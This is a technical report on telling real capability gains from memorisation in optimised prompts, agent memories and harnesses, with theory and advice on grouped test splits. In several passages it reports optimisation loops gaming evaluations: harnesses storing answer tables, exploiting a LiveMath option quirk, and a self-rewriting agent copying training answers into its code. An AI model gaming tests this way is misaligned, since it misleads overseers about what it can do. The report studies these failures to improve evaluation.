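# Out-of-distribution generalisation of learned prompts and memories: telling capability gains from memorised patterns

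## Prompts, memories and the ways they can raise a score

Prompt optimisation and agent memory are two ways of improving a system built on a large language model without changing the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. A prompt optimiser searches for better instructions. An agent is a language model that works in steps, calling tools or acting in an environment. Its memory collects lessons, worked examples or code from earlier tasks and adds them to the model's input on later ones. Both methods suit people who can use a commercial model only through its owner's interface and so cannot retrain it.

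Out-of-distribution generalisation is how well something learned on one collection of problems works on a different kind of problem, such as longer puzzles, another subject or another sort of spreadsheet. Published studies of prompts and memories often leave this unclear. In *Harness-Delta Attribution*, Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026) point out that studies do not always test on problems that were not used in the search, and that when they do, the test problems may share the quirks of the ones used for tuning.

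In this report, the solver model is the language model that answers the problems, and the learned artefact is whatever the method produces for it to use. The artefact can range from a single instruction to a harness, which is all the prompts, tools, memory and control code around the model.

### The learning loop

Most of these methods run a version of the same loop. The solver model attempts a batch of training problems with the current artefact. A second process, usually another call to a language model, reads the transcripts and marks and proposes an edit. The edited version replaces the old one if it scores higher.

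Write r(x, a) for the mark, usually 0 or 1, that the solver model earns on problem x with artefact a. The score of a on a set of problems D is the average mark:

S(a) = (1/|D|) × Σ r(x, a), summed over every x in D

Loops differ in which version they keep. In the experiments in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026), the proposing model receives the current instruction and four failures, then writes four rewrites. The loop adopts the best rewrite only if it scores higher than the current instruction. The loop that Ding and colleagues describe returns the highest-scoring version it has tried, including the starting one.

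The proposing model can be the solver itself or a stronger model. Ding and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 write harnesses for solvers as small as 0.8 billion parameters. A proposer that much stronger than the solver can write its own knowledge into the artefact, so a gain may not come from the training problems.

### Four kinds of learned artefact

Optimised instructions are the most familiar kind. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) introduced an optimiser of the same name that changes the prompt but not the model's weights. It splits its training data into a feedback set and a selection set. It runs a prompt on a small batch from the feedback set, then has a language model rewrite the prompt using the transcripts, the scores and any written feedback, such as compiler errors. If the new prompt does better on the same batch, GEPA scores it on the whole selection set. At the end, it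 returns the prompt with the best average on the selection set.

A learned prompt can contain both general rules and scraps of training data. One of the published examples starts as a single line asking for a search query, given a question and a summary of an earlier search's results. The finished prompt is many times longer. It includes an instruction for the solver model to look for whatever the first search missed, which is sound advice for almost any two-step search. It also includes a sample query about the population of the Madeira archipelago in 2011, which looks like a leftover from one training question.

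A soft prompt is made of vectors instead of words. A language model turns each token of its input (a word or part of a word) into a vector. In *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021) placed a few extra vectors in front of these and adjusted them by ordinary gradient training to make correct answers more likely. The artefact here does consist of trained weights, but the solver model's own weights stay frozen. The largest solver model had 11 billion weights, while a five-token soft prompt had 20,480. Gradient steps replace the proposer, but Lester and colleagues still used scores on a development set to decide which version to keep.

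Written memories are notes that an agent keeps from earlier tasks. The ExpeL agent (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2023) also learns without any change to model weights. It attempts each training task several times, reflects on its failures between attempts, and saves the transcripts. A language model then compares failed attempts with successful ones and maintains a list of insights by adding, editing, upvoting and downvoting them. A new insight starts with a count of two and is removed when its count reaches zero. On a test task, the solver model receives the whole list and the successful transcripts from the most similar training tasks.

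Some written memories have no separate training phase. Dynamic Cheatsheet (Suzgun, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) updates its notes while it works through the test questions. A curator, which can be the same language model under a different prompt, decides what to store without seeing the correct answers, so the loop's scoring step relies only on the model's assessment of its own work.

Trained memory policies learn when to recall something and what to recall. In *MemGen* (Zhang, Fu and Yan, 2025), the core model that does the reasoning is frozen, and two small adapters (sets of extra weights attached to it) hold everything learned. One adapter, the trigger, reads the core model's internal state at punctuation marks and determines whether to interrupt. It is trained by reinforcement learning, with a penalty for interrupting too often. When it interrupts, the other adapter, the weaver,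 produces a short run of vectors, between two and eight in the main experiments, which the core model takes in before it continues writing. The original weights are unchanged but the system has new ones, so whether this counts as leaving the model alone is partly a matter of definition.

Anyone can read a text artefact, such as a GEPA prompt or an ExpeL list, and look for suspicious details. Vectors are harder to inspect. Lester and colleagues could not interpret their learned prompts, apart from traces of the answer labels they had used as starting values, and Zhang and colleagues describe MemGen's memories as unreadable to humans. Such prompts and memories can only be checked by testing the model's behaviour.

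### Four sets of problems

A small example fixes the vocabulary for those tests. Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *TextReg*, optimised prompts on logic puzzles in which the solver model works out the order of three objects from a few clues, and then tested them on puzzles with five and seven objects. A full study of this kind needs four sets:

- The training set holds the three-object puzzles whose transcripts the proposer reads.
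- The selection set holds further three-object puzzles, used to score candidate prompts and choose a winner. Many papers call it the validation set.
- The in-distribution test set holds three-object puzzles that played no part in writing or choosing the prompt.
- The shifted test set holds puzzles that differ in a stated way, here in having seven objects.

The selection set is not a fair test of the chosen prompt, because its scores were used to choose that prompt. This is easy to miss because the proposer may never see the set's contents.

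Suppose, with invented numbers, that the solver model alone gets 70% of three-object and 40% of seven-object puzzles right, and that an optimised prompt lifts these to 82% and 43%. The in-distribution gain is 12 points and the transferred gain, measured on the shifted test set, is 3 points, so the retained share is 3/12, or a quarter. Fu and colleagues warn of this pattern, in which a prompt can keep working on unseen samples from its source but get worse on harder variants.

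Researchers have to judge how different two problems must be to belong to different families. Piao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Do Self-Evolving Skills Generalize to Held-Out Tasks?*, trained on some code repositories and medical specialties, tested on others, and described this as generalisation within one type of task. Another researcher could reasonably say that the same test sets come from a shifted distribution. The term "held-out" is therefore not very informative on its own, and a study has to state how its test problems differ from its training problems.

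### Six explanations for a higher score

Ideally, a prompt or memory raises a score because it contains a transferable procedure. Fu and colleagues give an example from object counting, which is to list each item one by one before giving the total. That rule doesn't depend on which items appear. Their contrasting example, to count tomatoes as vegetables and not as fruits, can help only when tomatoes appear.

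The artefact may instead contain stored answers. ALFWorld is a text simulation of household chores, and one harness that Ding and colleagues examined included a table of 47 objects and the places where each was likely to be. With that table and some fixed recipes, the harness completed every task in the search set without calling the solver model. In a milder form, an edit turns a detail from some training problems into a rule for all of them. Piao and colleagues found one edit that took an instruction to create a summary file when the task required one and made it apply to every task. The training score rose by 5 points and the test score fell by 5.

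A shortcut exploits the way a benchmark was built. In LiveMath, a multiple-choice test of research-level mathematics, 21 of the 35 questions in the search set had an option along the lines of "one of the other options is correct, but a stronger result can be proved". That option was right all 21 times. Three different optimisation frameworks found this pattern, and each wrote it into its artefact. Testing on fresh questions from the same benchmark did not reveal the shortcut, because those questions had the same pattern. One evolved harness correctly answered all 53 test questions that had this option, but only 22 of the 71 that did not.

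Lucky selection can raise a score even when the artefact's text has no flaw. On a selection set of 16 problems, one lucky answer adds 6.25 points. Two equally good prompts will often get different scores, and the loop keeps the luckier one. Hu and Tang define a candidate's inflation as its score on the selection set minus its accuracy on held-out problems. The reported gain therefore exceeds the held-out gain by the final version's inflation minus the starting version's.

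Extra computation can also be mistaken for learning. A harness may have the solver model answer five times and take a majority vote, which often helps but needs no learning loop. Memories also add computation because they lengthen the input and require more calls to the model. Dong, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Is One Score Enough?* that even simple methods that paste in past examples used more than four times as many tokens as the same model without a memory.

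Finally, the artefact may help the solver model use an ability it already had. Agrawal and colleagues showed that a prompt can also block such an ability, by making GEPA search for a prompt that lowers scores. The prompt it found added trivia about honey and dolphins to an ordinary instruction, and accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems fell from 76% to 10%. The solver model could still do the mathematics, but in most responses it copied the placeholder from the formatting instruction where its answer should have gone. An optimiser that started from this prompt and repaired it could raise the score by 66 points without teaching the model any mathematics.

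These explanations lead to different expectations about fresh problems:

| Explanation | Unseen problems from the training families | New families |
|---|---|---|
| Transferable procedure | Gain persists | Gain persists wherever the procedure applies |
| Stored answers | Gain only where problems recur or nearly recur | No gain, or a loss if old answers mislead the solver model |
| Benchmark shortcut | Gain persists | No gain, unless the new problems share the same quirk |
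| Lucky selection | Gain shrinks or vanishes | No gain beyond any real merit the artefact has |
| Extra computation | Gain persists, but the solver model alone matches it on an equal budget | The same, wherever extra attempts help |
| Better use of an existing ability | Gain persists, though a short generic instruction may do as well | Gain persists where the solver model underuses the same ability |

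A gain that falls to zero on new problem families could therefore have come from stored answers, a shortcut, luck or a sound procedure that doesn't apply to the new problems. A gain that persists is also ambiguous, because extra computation can carry over just as well as a procedure can.

The table also applies only if the new families are new to whatever wrote the artefact. Ding and colleagues withheld several ALFWorld task types from the search and still got near-perfect test scores. Their explanation is that the strong proposing model probably already knew this well-known benchmark, so its recipes covered tasks that the loop had never shown it.

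A score can rise for several reasons at once. One LiveMath harness in the same study raised its solver model's score by 20 points, or seven more correct answers on 35 questions. According to the study, four of the seven came from shortcuts and two from extra computation, which leaves one that might reflect a real improvement. On held-out questions, this harness did worse than the one it had started from.

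Memorising is not always a fault. Agrawal and colleagues also used GEPA to write fast low-level code for particular chips, and they deliberately used the same list of tasks for training and selection because they wanted good solutions to those tasks. Memorising can also help with recurring work. Zhao and colleagues note that an agent that meets a familiar task need only imitate its stored success. Dynamic Cheatsheet shows this in the Game of 24, a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. Early in the sequence, GPT-4o wrote a short program that tries every combination, and the memory stored it. Accuracy reached 99%, against 19% with the same instructions and an empty memory. That result is a fair forecast of accuracy on the next Game of 24 puzzle, but it doesn't predict accuracy on geometry problems.

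## What a prompt or memory can add to a fixed model

A prompt or memory changes only the input to a language model with fixed weights, so removing it leaves the solver model exactly as it was. Any gain therefore comes from the model and the prompt or memory together. Xu, Dai and Zhang (2026) build on this point in *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory*. They argue that an agent that only writes notes may do much better with them, but what it can do without them never changes.

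So a "genuine capability gain" has to mean that the model and artefact together can do something that the model could not do alone. There are three main ways this might happen:

- The artefact can supply missing information. A solver model cannot know a hospital protocol that came out after its training ended, but it can read one.
- It can select an ability that the model already has. After a film review, a model might continue the review, label its sentiment or translate it into French, and an instruction settles which. Researchers call this elicitation.
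- It can combine abilities into a procedure that the model did not use before, such as sorting a list and then adding one to each number.

These overlap, since a written procedure is also information. Only the last looks much like a new ability, and even then its parts must already exist in the model.

A small experiment in *Skill Neologisms* (Berthon, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2026) shows how elicitation depends on what the model knows. The researchers gave several open models three worked examples of a logical operation on three-bit strings. For XOR, adding the operation's name to the prompt raised accuracy more than adding a written definition did. For XNOR, whose name is about 15 times rarer in print, neither the name nor the definition helped.

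### What a prefix changes in attention

Large language models are transformers, networks that move information between tokens through attention. In an attention layer, each position in the text takes a weighted average of information from the positions it can attend to. The weight that position i gives to position j is A(i, j), and the weights for each i add up to 1.

Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, worked out what happens to these weights in prefix-tuning, which places learned vectors in front of the content at every layer. Any written or soft prompt has an equivalent prefix, so limits on prefixes apply to prompts too. If position i gives a share p(i) of its attention to a one-vector prefix, its weights on the content become:

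new A(i, j) = A(i, j) × (1 − p(i))

Suppose a word gives weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to three other words, and the prefix takes half of its attention. The weights fall to 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, which is still a ratio of 6 to 3 to 1. No prefix can make the word attend more to the third word than to the first. The layer's output at that position becomes:

new output(i) = p(i) × v + (1 − p(i)) × old output(i)

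Here v is a vector that depends on the prefix but not on the content. The prefix shifts the output in a fixed direction, and the content affects only the size of the shift. A longer prefix allows more directions, at most one per prefix vector. Changing the model's weights, by contrast, can change the ratios.

Petrov and colleagues then trained small transformers on simple number tasks and tried to teach them others with a prefix:

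| What the model had learned | What the prefix had to produce | Accuracy with the prefix |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting upwards | Sorting downwards | 0% |
| Sorting upwards, sorting downwards, adding 1, adding 2 | Any one of the four on demand | 90–98% |
| The same four tasks, in a deeper model | Sorting upwards and then adding 1 | 93% |
| The same four tasks, in a deeper model | Replacing each number with how often it occurs | 1% |

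Retraining all the weights of the first model taught it to sort in descending order with 85% accuracy. Using LoRA, which trains a small add-on to the weights, also taught a four-layer model the counting task, with 92% accuracy. A prefix with the same number of trainable values got 0%, so a lack of trainable values does not explain its failure.

These zeros may not carry over to a large model. The exact result holds within one layer. A prefix's effect on one layer changes the input to the next, so it can change attention in later layers, though Petrov and colleagues argue that it does so less flexibly than retraining. They also leave open whether the same limits apply to text placed after the question, and how much the limits matter in models with very broad training. A large model has already learned to sort in both directions and to count. It can also write out its working, so that each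 step becomes input for the next, whereas these small models had to answer directly. An instruction to list objects one by one before giving a total uses this ability.

### Prompts as evidence about the task

A second theory starts from how models learn to predict text. Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, consider a network that trains on sequences from many different tasks without being told which task produced which sequence. If the network is flexible enough and its training fully converges, it behaves like a Bayesian predictor. It gives each possible task a probability, revises those probabilities as it reads, and averages the tasks' predictions:

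P(next token | text so far) = Σ P(next token | text so far, task) × P(task | text so far), summed over tasks

On this account, a prompt is evidence that can make one task more probable than another, but it cannot raise the probability of a task whose prior probability was zero. Genewein and colleagues show that some prompt can make the predictor close to optimal if the target is a single task covered in training.

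The main example is a predictor trained on coin flips, where each sequence comes from a coin with its own chance of heads, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. After seeing h heads in n flips, the ideal predictor gives heads a probability of (h + 1)/(n + 2). It can be adapted to a coin that lands heads 20% of the time by showing it flips from that coin. After 200 heads in 1,000 flips, it gives heads a probability of 201/1,002, or about 20.1%.

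Now suppose that each new sequence comes from one of two coins, equally likely, with a 20% and an 80% chance of heads. An ideal predictor for this target starts at 50% and updates quickly. After two heads in a row, it assigns a 94% probability to the 80% coin and predicts heads with a probability of 76%. No prefix of flips makes the fixed model behave this way. A prefix of mostly tails makes it expect the 20% coin, which is wrong for half the sequences, and a balanced prefix makes it expect a fair coin, which is never right. After any prefix, the model's distribution over possible biases has a single peak, but matching this target requires two. Both coins were well within the training range, so the failure isn't caused by missing knowledge.

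The experiments matched the theory. A soft prompt of six vectors made a small transformer optimal for the single coin, and beat every possible sequence of six actual flips. On the two-coin target, a soft prompt helped, but no kind of prefix reached the optimum, even a soft prompt of 25 vectors. Both retraining all the weights and using LoRA reached it.

Soft prompts can apparently create some behaviour in an untrained network, as well as elicit what training put there. Genewein and colleagues also tuned soft prompts for a transformer with random weights, which had no learned skills to select, and got nearly optimal predictions. The predictions got worse rapidly once sequences ran past the 50 flips used in tuning.

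The theory is hard to apply to a particular large model because nobody can list the tasks its training covered. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that this makes it difficult to define "substantially new". The form of the prompt also matters. The coin predictor could read only flips, while a language model can read the sentence "the coin is one of these two". Following that description may be a single task the model already knows, in which case the two-coin obstacle would not arise.

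### A new operation with frozen weights

Berthon and colleagues provide the best evidence here that a model can learn something new without changing its weights. They first trained a model with half a billion weights to carry out seven operations on strings of digits, such as sorting, reversing and adding one to each digit, and to chain them together. They then froze the model and trained 20 soft tokens for each of two new operations: SHIFT, which moves the last digit to the front, and INV-POL, which replaces even digits with 1 and odd digits with 0. The soft tokens replaced the operation's name in the prompt, and the training examples mixed the new operation with familiar ones.

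Accuracy was close to perfect on pairings with operations seen in the soft tokens' training. On pairings with an operation held out from that training, SHIFT averaged 72% and INV-POL 85%. An ordinary soft prompt at the start of the input transferred less well, and LoRA, which does change the weights, transferred worst. In a test with one held-out operation, adding capacity by using more than 20 soft tokens lowered accuracy on the held-out pairings, while accuracy on the familiar ones stayed near perfect.

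It is debatable whether these operations were new. Adding one to a digit switches it between odd and even (if 9 wraps round to 0), so INV-POL gives the same result as two of the original seven operations in sequence, adding one and then marking odd digits 1 and even digits 0. For example, 472 becomes 583 and then 101. This looks like a case of prefixes combining existing abilities, which Petrov and colleagues found they could do. No combination of the seven produces SHIFT, though the model may have seen rotated strings in its original training on text. The results don't refute the earlier limits, but they show that a frozen model can gain a reusable operation when it already has the component abilities.

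### How much a prompt can hold

Stored answers need room. Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers*, proved a limit by counting. A model can tell apart only so many prompts of a given length. If there are more possible sets of answers than distinguishable prompts, most of those sets are out of reach. For a prompt of M vectors and k questions with answers of m tokens each, the reachable share shrinks exponentially once:

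k > (M/m) × log(3Lr/ε) / log(r/3ε)

Here r is the largest size a token's vector can have, ε is the error allowed in the output, and L measures how much the model's output can change when its input changes. The last fraction does not depend on the prompt's length, so capacity grows at most in proportion to length. As a made-up example, if the fraction were 6, a prompt of 100 vectors could hold about 60 answers of ten tokens, and one of 200 vectors about 120.

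The limit applies to arbitrary answers, but a short rule can determine many more. For example, "reverse the digits" determines the answers to billions of questions. A short prompt that gets more unrelated answers right than it could store must contain something more general, but in practice prompts can store too much for this to be a useful test. A text prompt of 1,000 tokens, drawn from a vocabulary of 50,000, can carry about 15,600 bits. An answer to a four-option question takes two bits, so the prompt could in principle encode 7,800 answers, far more than most selection sets contain.

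Meyer and colleagues also proved that a prompt's storage is limited, however long the prompt is. For a model of realistic size, the formula gives an astronomically high limit, so the theorem doesn't show where a memory used in practice would run out of room. In *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found a different problem, which also concerns extreme lengths. If a text prompt is long enough relative to the question and answer, it drowns out the question, and the model tends towards the same answer for every question of the same length that ends in the same token.

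### Why a few examples can be enough

Room to memorise doesn't mean that an optimiser will memorise. A generalisation bound limits how far a prompt's success rate on a sample can lie from its success rate on all problems of the same kind. Yu and colleagues proved one for text prompts. Take N examples drawn independently, a vocabulary of T tokens and any prompt of at most L tokens. With probability 1 − δ over the draw of examples:

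gap ≤ (√(8L ln(T + 1)) + √(0.5 ln(1/δ))) / √N

This bound covers every prompt of that length at once, so it holds for whichever one the optimiser picks. For 100-token prompts, a vocabulary of 50,000 and 95% confidence, it takes about 890,000 examples to guarantee a gap of at most 10 percentage points. With 300 examples, the formula allows a gap of 544 points, so it guarantees nothing.

Little improvement on this is possible without further assumptions. Yu and colleagues also constructed a transformer and a set of problems for which each prompt produces the right answers for one particular sample and for little else. By their formula, a prompt of about 120 tokens is enough to do this for a sample of 300 examples. Real language models aren't built that way, and real optimisers don't choose evenly among all strings of tokens.

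A prior over prompts makes use of this. It is a probability for each possible prompt, fixed without looking at the examples that will score it. A language model can provide one, since it already assigns a probability to any piece of text. For a single chosen prompt and m examples, a standard form of the resulting guarantee is:

true error ≤ error on the examples + √((ln(1/P) + ln(m/δ)) / 2m)

P is the prompt's probability under the prior, so ln(1/P) is larger for unusual wording than for plain, expected wording. Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, tested the idea on detecting hate speech in online comments. They first gave the language model a sentence describing the task, which made sensible prompts for it more probable. For the prompt "Is this hate speech?", ln(1/P) was 17.4. This is equivalent to choosing among 36 million equally likely prompts, far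 fewer than the roughly 3 × 10²³ possible strings of five tokens. With 200 examples and 90% confidence, the formula above adds 25 percentage points to the observed error. For a longer prompt, which the optimiser had tuned for accuracy alone, ln(1/P) was 83.3 and the formula adds 48 points.

Madras and colleagues used a related formula and between 150 and 300 examples to guarantee an error below 47% for the short prompt. Its measured error was 13.1% in training and 11.2% on the test, so the guarantee is loose, but it is better than guessing. The prompt tuned for accuracy had the lowest training error, 8.7%, but a higher test error, 14.1%. This is what we would expect if odd details in a prompt are a sign of overfitting, although the confidence intervals overlapped and the difference may be chance.

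This kind of bound is weak for long memories. Several thousand tokens of specific notes are so improbable as text that, with a few hundred examples, the bound guarantees nothing about them, even if they work well.

A more basic limit is that "true error" means average error over the distribution that supplied the examples. The formula has no term for a change of topic, size or difficulty. For example, the LiveMath shortcut of picking the "stronger result" option is a short rule in ordinary words, so its complexity penalty under a sensible prior could be small, and it keeps working on fresh LiveMath questions. A bound could correctly guarantee the shortcut's accuracy on those questions, but the guarantee would not extend to mathematics from another source.

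### The case against retrieved memory

Xu and colleagues do address new kinds of problem. Their target is an agent that stores past cases and looks up the most relevant ones, and their question is how it copes when a problem combines two familiar ideas in an unfamiliar pair. The argument has four premises:

1. A domain has k basic concepts, and some operation gives the right answer for each pair. There are N = k(k − 1)/2 pairs, all equally likely in the test.
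2. The memory holds the answers to n of these pairs, and the agent always gets those right.
3. On every other pair, the frozen model reads the retrieved examples and reasons as well as it can, but its accuracy never exceeds a ceiling c, which is below 1.
4. The operation belongs to a family simple enough for a suitable learner to find it by changing weights, using a number of examples that depends on the family's complexity and not on N.

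The first three premises limit the agent's accuracy to n/N + (1 − n/N) × c. To reach a target accuracy g above c, the memory therefore needs:

n ≥ N × (g − c) / (1 − c)

With 100 concepts there are 4,950 pairs. If the model gets 50% of unfamiliar pairs right and the target is 90% overall, the memory must hold 3,960 pairs. With 200 concepts it must hold 15,920. This requirement grows with the square of the number of concepts, while the requirement for weight training may hardly grow under the fourth premise. Xu and colleagues call the difference a generalisation gap.

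The algebra is sound, so the argument depends on its premises, mainly the ceiling c. If c is 80%, the memory in the smaller domain needs 2,475 pairs. If c is 90%, it needs none, because the model already meets the target. Xu and colleagues accept the obvious objection that a model can work out a rule from what it reads and apply it to new cases. They cite prompting methods that get models to break an unfamiliar task into steps and infer an operation missing from their training, and they state that their theorem does not apply once accuracy in context reaches the target.

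The reply is strongest for memories that contain more than individual cases. The program that Dynamic Cheatsheet stored for the Game of 24 covers every puzzle of that type, so a single entry raises c close to 1. The theorem assumes that c stays fixed as the memory grows, which fits a collection of old transcripts better than a memory whose curator rewrites them into rules.

The third and fourth premises are also hard to satisfy together. If the answers follow no pattern, the model can only guess at unfamiliar pairs, even after weight training. If the pattern is simple, weight training will capture it, but a capable model may well infer it from the examples without training. The gap requires an operation that is regular enough to learn through training but too unfamiliar to infer from reading the examples. Xu and colleagues suggest recent clinical protocols, a company's legal conventions and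 specialised engineering standards. These are plausible, though many such fields have written rules that could be stored directly in the memory.

The limited evidence is mixed. When Berthon and colleagues tested their frozen model on combining SHIFT and INV-POL, it did worse with up to 100 worked examples of each operation in the prompt than with the soft tokens. That small model therefore did have a ceiling on what it could learn from examples. But LoRA had the worst transfer to held-out operations in the same study, so changing the weights doesn't guarantee the success assumed in the fourth premise. Xu and colleagues cite one comparison in which agents did better with their reflections trained into weights than stored as text, with a wider margin on unfamiliar types of question. They cite another in which training and in-context examples generalised about equally well. They have not tested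 a leading model with equal computation for both approaches.

Their claim about persistence still holds, because an ability that depends on a note is lost when the note is removed. This matters most to someone who wants the model to work without its memory. For an agent that always has its memory, the quantity to measure is c. We can measure it by keeping some combinations out of the memory and testing the agent on them.

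## Building test sets from problem families never trained on

Any set of unseen problems is enough to expose an artefact that stores answers to individual problems. In *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer*, Xu (2026) had language models repeatedly rewrite their own harnesses. In one run on GAIA2, a benchmark of requests in simulated phone apps, the model copied the text and answers of training tasks into its harness code. Its training score rose from 32% to 55%, but its score on unseen tasks rose only from 44% to 47%.

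An artefact can also store a pattern that fits a whole family, such as the formula behind one type of word problem. A random split won't detect this, because it puts problems from the same families in both the training and test sets. A grouped split assigns each family entirely to one set or the other.

### Building the split

1. Define the family. Decide what a memorising artefact could reuse, and treat all problems that share it as one family. This might be the template for word problems, the repository for coding tasks, or the source document for reading questions.
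2. Label every problem with its family. If a problem belongs to two families, merge them or drop the problem.
3. Assign whole families to the training set, the selection set or the shifted test set. Hold back a few problems from the training families as an in-distribution test set.
4. Search for duplicates and near-duplicates across the sets.
5. Freeze the test sets before learning starts, and open them only after freezing the artefact too.

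In an invented example, 100 word problems are made from 20 templates, five from each. The solver model alone gets half of them right. A memory stores the formula for every template in the training set, and the solver model never fails when it has the right formula. The memory makes no difference on other templates.

A random split puts 60 problems in training, 20 in selection and 20 in the test. The chance that all four relatives of a test problem miss the training set is (39/99) × (38/98) × (37/97) × (36/96), or about 2%. The memory therefore holds the formula for nearly every test problem. A grouped split with 12 templates in training, four in selection and four in the test leaves it with none of them. Now suppose that a second memory also contains a sound general rule, which raises accuracy on unfamiliar templates to 60%:

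| Contents of the memory | Test accuracy, random split | Test accuracy, grouped split |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 50% |
| Formulas only | 99% | 50% |
| Formulas and a general rule | 99% | 60% |

The random split cannot tell the two memories apart.

Grouping problems by family makes the test less precise, because a model that solves one problem in a family is more likely to solve the others. If n problems come in families of m, and results within a family have a correlation of ρ, they carry about as much information as n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent problems. With 20 problems in families of five and a correlation of 0.5, that is about seven independent problems. For the same number of problems, many small families therefore give a more precise test than a few large ones.

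How broad a problem family should be depends on the claim being tested. A rule that solves every problem about trains is general if the claim is about train problems, but narrow if the claim is about mathematics.

The selection set needs a range of families too, since an edit can help some and ruin others. One late edit in Xu's experiments made the harness end a task as soon as the agent messaged the user. The edit came from a batch with four GAIA2 tasks, which covered three of the benchmark's five categories. The new harness solved 38 unseen tasks from those three categories, the same number as an earlier version, but the number solved in the other two categories fell from nine to zero. Xu's loop had no selection set and accepted any version that ran.

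A search for duplicates can start with exact matches, then repeat the comparison with names and numbers masked to find problems from the same template. Shared runs of words reveal partial copies. Finding paraphrases requires comparing meanings and having a person read some of the problems. *TransHarness* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) learned harness changes from tasks in 11 code repositories and tested them on tasks from 91 others. It found no overlap in standardised repository names, task identifiers or full instructions.

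Information can also leak in from outside the dataset. One harness optimiser normally uses an agent to search external sources for harnesses already tuned to the benchmark. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) switched that agent off so that any gain had to come from the training feedback.

Any test set used to make a decision becomes a selection set. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Bad Genius*, guarded against this by dividing 246 questions about US Treasury documents by role. They used 49 to improve the harness, 49 to look for weaknesses in it and 72 to confirm those weaknesses, and kept 76 sealed until the end. All 246 concerned the same collection of documents, so the sealed questions were an in-distribution test.

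### Kinds of shift

A shifted test set can differ from the training problems in small or large ways, and each kind of shift counts against different explanations for a gain:

| Shift | What success counts against | What could still explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Reworded items | Reliance on exact wording | Stored answers that the solver model matches by meaning |
| Changed numbers | Stored final answers | A stored formula for each template |
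| Larger instances | A stored table of small cases | A program for one kind of puzzle |
| New topics | Stored facts about the old topics | Quirks of format that run through the dataset |
| New domains | Recipes for one field | Extra computation, or a reminder to use an existing ability |
| New benchmarks | Quirks of the old benchmark | The same quirks in the new one, extra computation, or earlier exposure to the test |

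An artefact that succeeds on a shift near the bottom of the table may still fail on one above it. For example, it might help on a new benchmark that has short problems but fail on longer versions of its training problems.

Xia and colleagues also measured how large their shift was. They had a language model label each task by its area of use, then calculated the total variation distance between the training and test sets:

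distance = ½ × Σ |share of training tasks − share of test tasks|, summed over categories

The distance is 0 if the two sets have the same mix of categories and 1 if they have none in common. Tasks about product workflows made up 59% of their training set but 3% of DeepSWE, one of their test benchmarks. For programming and development, the shares were 11% and 67%. Over all six categories, the distance was 0.70. Random splits within DeepSWE gave an average of 0.13, so holding out part of the same benchmark would have tested a much smaller shift. The distance depends on which categories are used, and two sets with the same mix can still differ in difficulty.

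### An early demonstration with prompts

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) showed early on, in *Robust Prompt Optimization for Large Language Models Against Distribution Shifts*, that optimised prompts are vulnerable to subpopulation shift, where the task stays the same but the cases come from a different group. For example, a system might judge the sentiment of local business reviews at first and online shopping reviews later.

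They used 16 datasets covering six language tasks, which gave 30 pairs of a source dataset and a target dataset. For each dataset, an optimiser called APE had a language model propose instructions from a few examples and kept the one that scored best on a validation sample. The solver model was a version of GPT-3.5 from March 2023. Li and colleagues then tested each source prompt on the target dataset and compared it with a prompt optimised on the target itself, averaging over five runs. These are some of the pairs with the largest differences, in both directions:

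| Source dataset | Target dataset | Source prompt on target | Target's own prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp reviews | Flipkart reviews | 78.4 | 85.1 |
| Flipkart reviews | Yelp reviews | 69.1 | 79.7 |
| SocialIQA (common sense) | OpenbookQA (common sense) | 71.2 | 80.1 |
| OpenbookQA | SocialIQA | 79.9 | 75.6 |
| DROP, numerical answers | DROP, answers quoted from the text | 20.1 | 63.1 |
| DROP, answers quoted from the text | DROP, numerical answers | 57.7 | 51.9 |

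The DROP scores include partial credit for overlapping words, while the other scores are accuracies. The fall to 20.1 could have a simple cause, such as an instruction in the prompt to answer with a number.

Li and colleagues found no large performance gaps in natural language inference, textual entailment or dialogue, even though some of those datasets were designed to mislead models. Some prompts trained on a source dataset even outperformed the prompt trained on the target dataset. OpenbookQA had the most varied wording of the three common-sense datasets, which may have made its prompt broader. But similarity in wording and label frequencies did not explain the results on every task.

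A prompt can score below the target dataset's own prompt and still have a positive transferred gain. Li and colleagues separately tested simple prompts written by people, which scored 60.0 on OpenbookQA, 80.0 on Flipkart and 37.1 on the quoted DROP answers. Compared with these, the SocialIQA prompt gained 11.2 points on OpenbookQA, although it trailed that dataset's own prompt by 8.9. The Yelp prompt scored 1.6 points below the human-written prompt on Flipkart, and the DROP prompt scored 17.0 points below it on the quoted DROP answers.

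Their remedy was to give the optimiser target questions without the answers. They labelled each question by a vote across several prompts and added those with enough agreement to the training data. This raised accuracy on Flipkart from 78.4% to 80.5% and on OpenbookQA from 71.2% to 78.7%. The method helps someone who already has the new questions, but the target is then no longer an unseen family, so testing transfer would require a third dataset.

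### Learning on one benchmark and testing on another

Wang and colleagues took their training and test tasks from the same benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2.1, which covers command-line work. They split its 89 tasks into 45 for training, 10 for selection and 34 for testing. On the test tasks, the optimised harness raised the score by 1.2 points with Claude Opus 4.6, left it unchanged with GPT-5.4 and lowered it by 1.4 points with GPT-5.4 mini. The average score was 63.2% both before and after optimisation.

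They read this as severe overfitting, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. Even when they searched and tested on the same tasks, single-attempt accuracy rose only from 67.6% to 69.7%, so there was little gain to lose on other tasks. That rise is also smaller than the roughly 3 points that one task out of 34 is worth.

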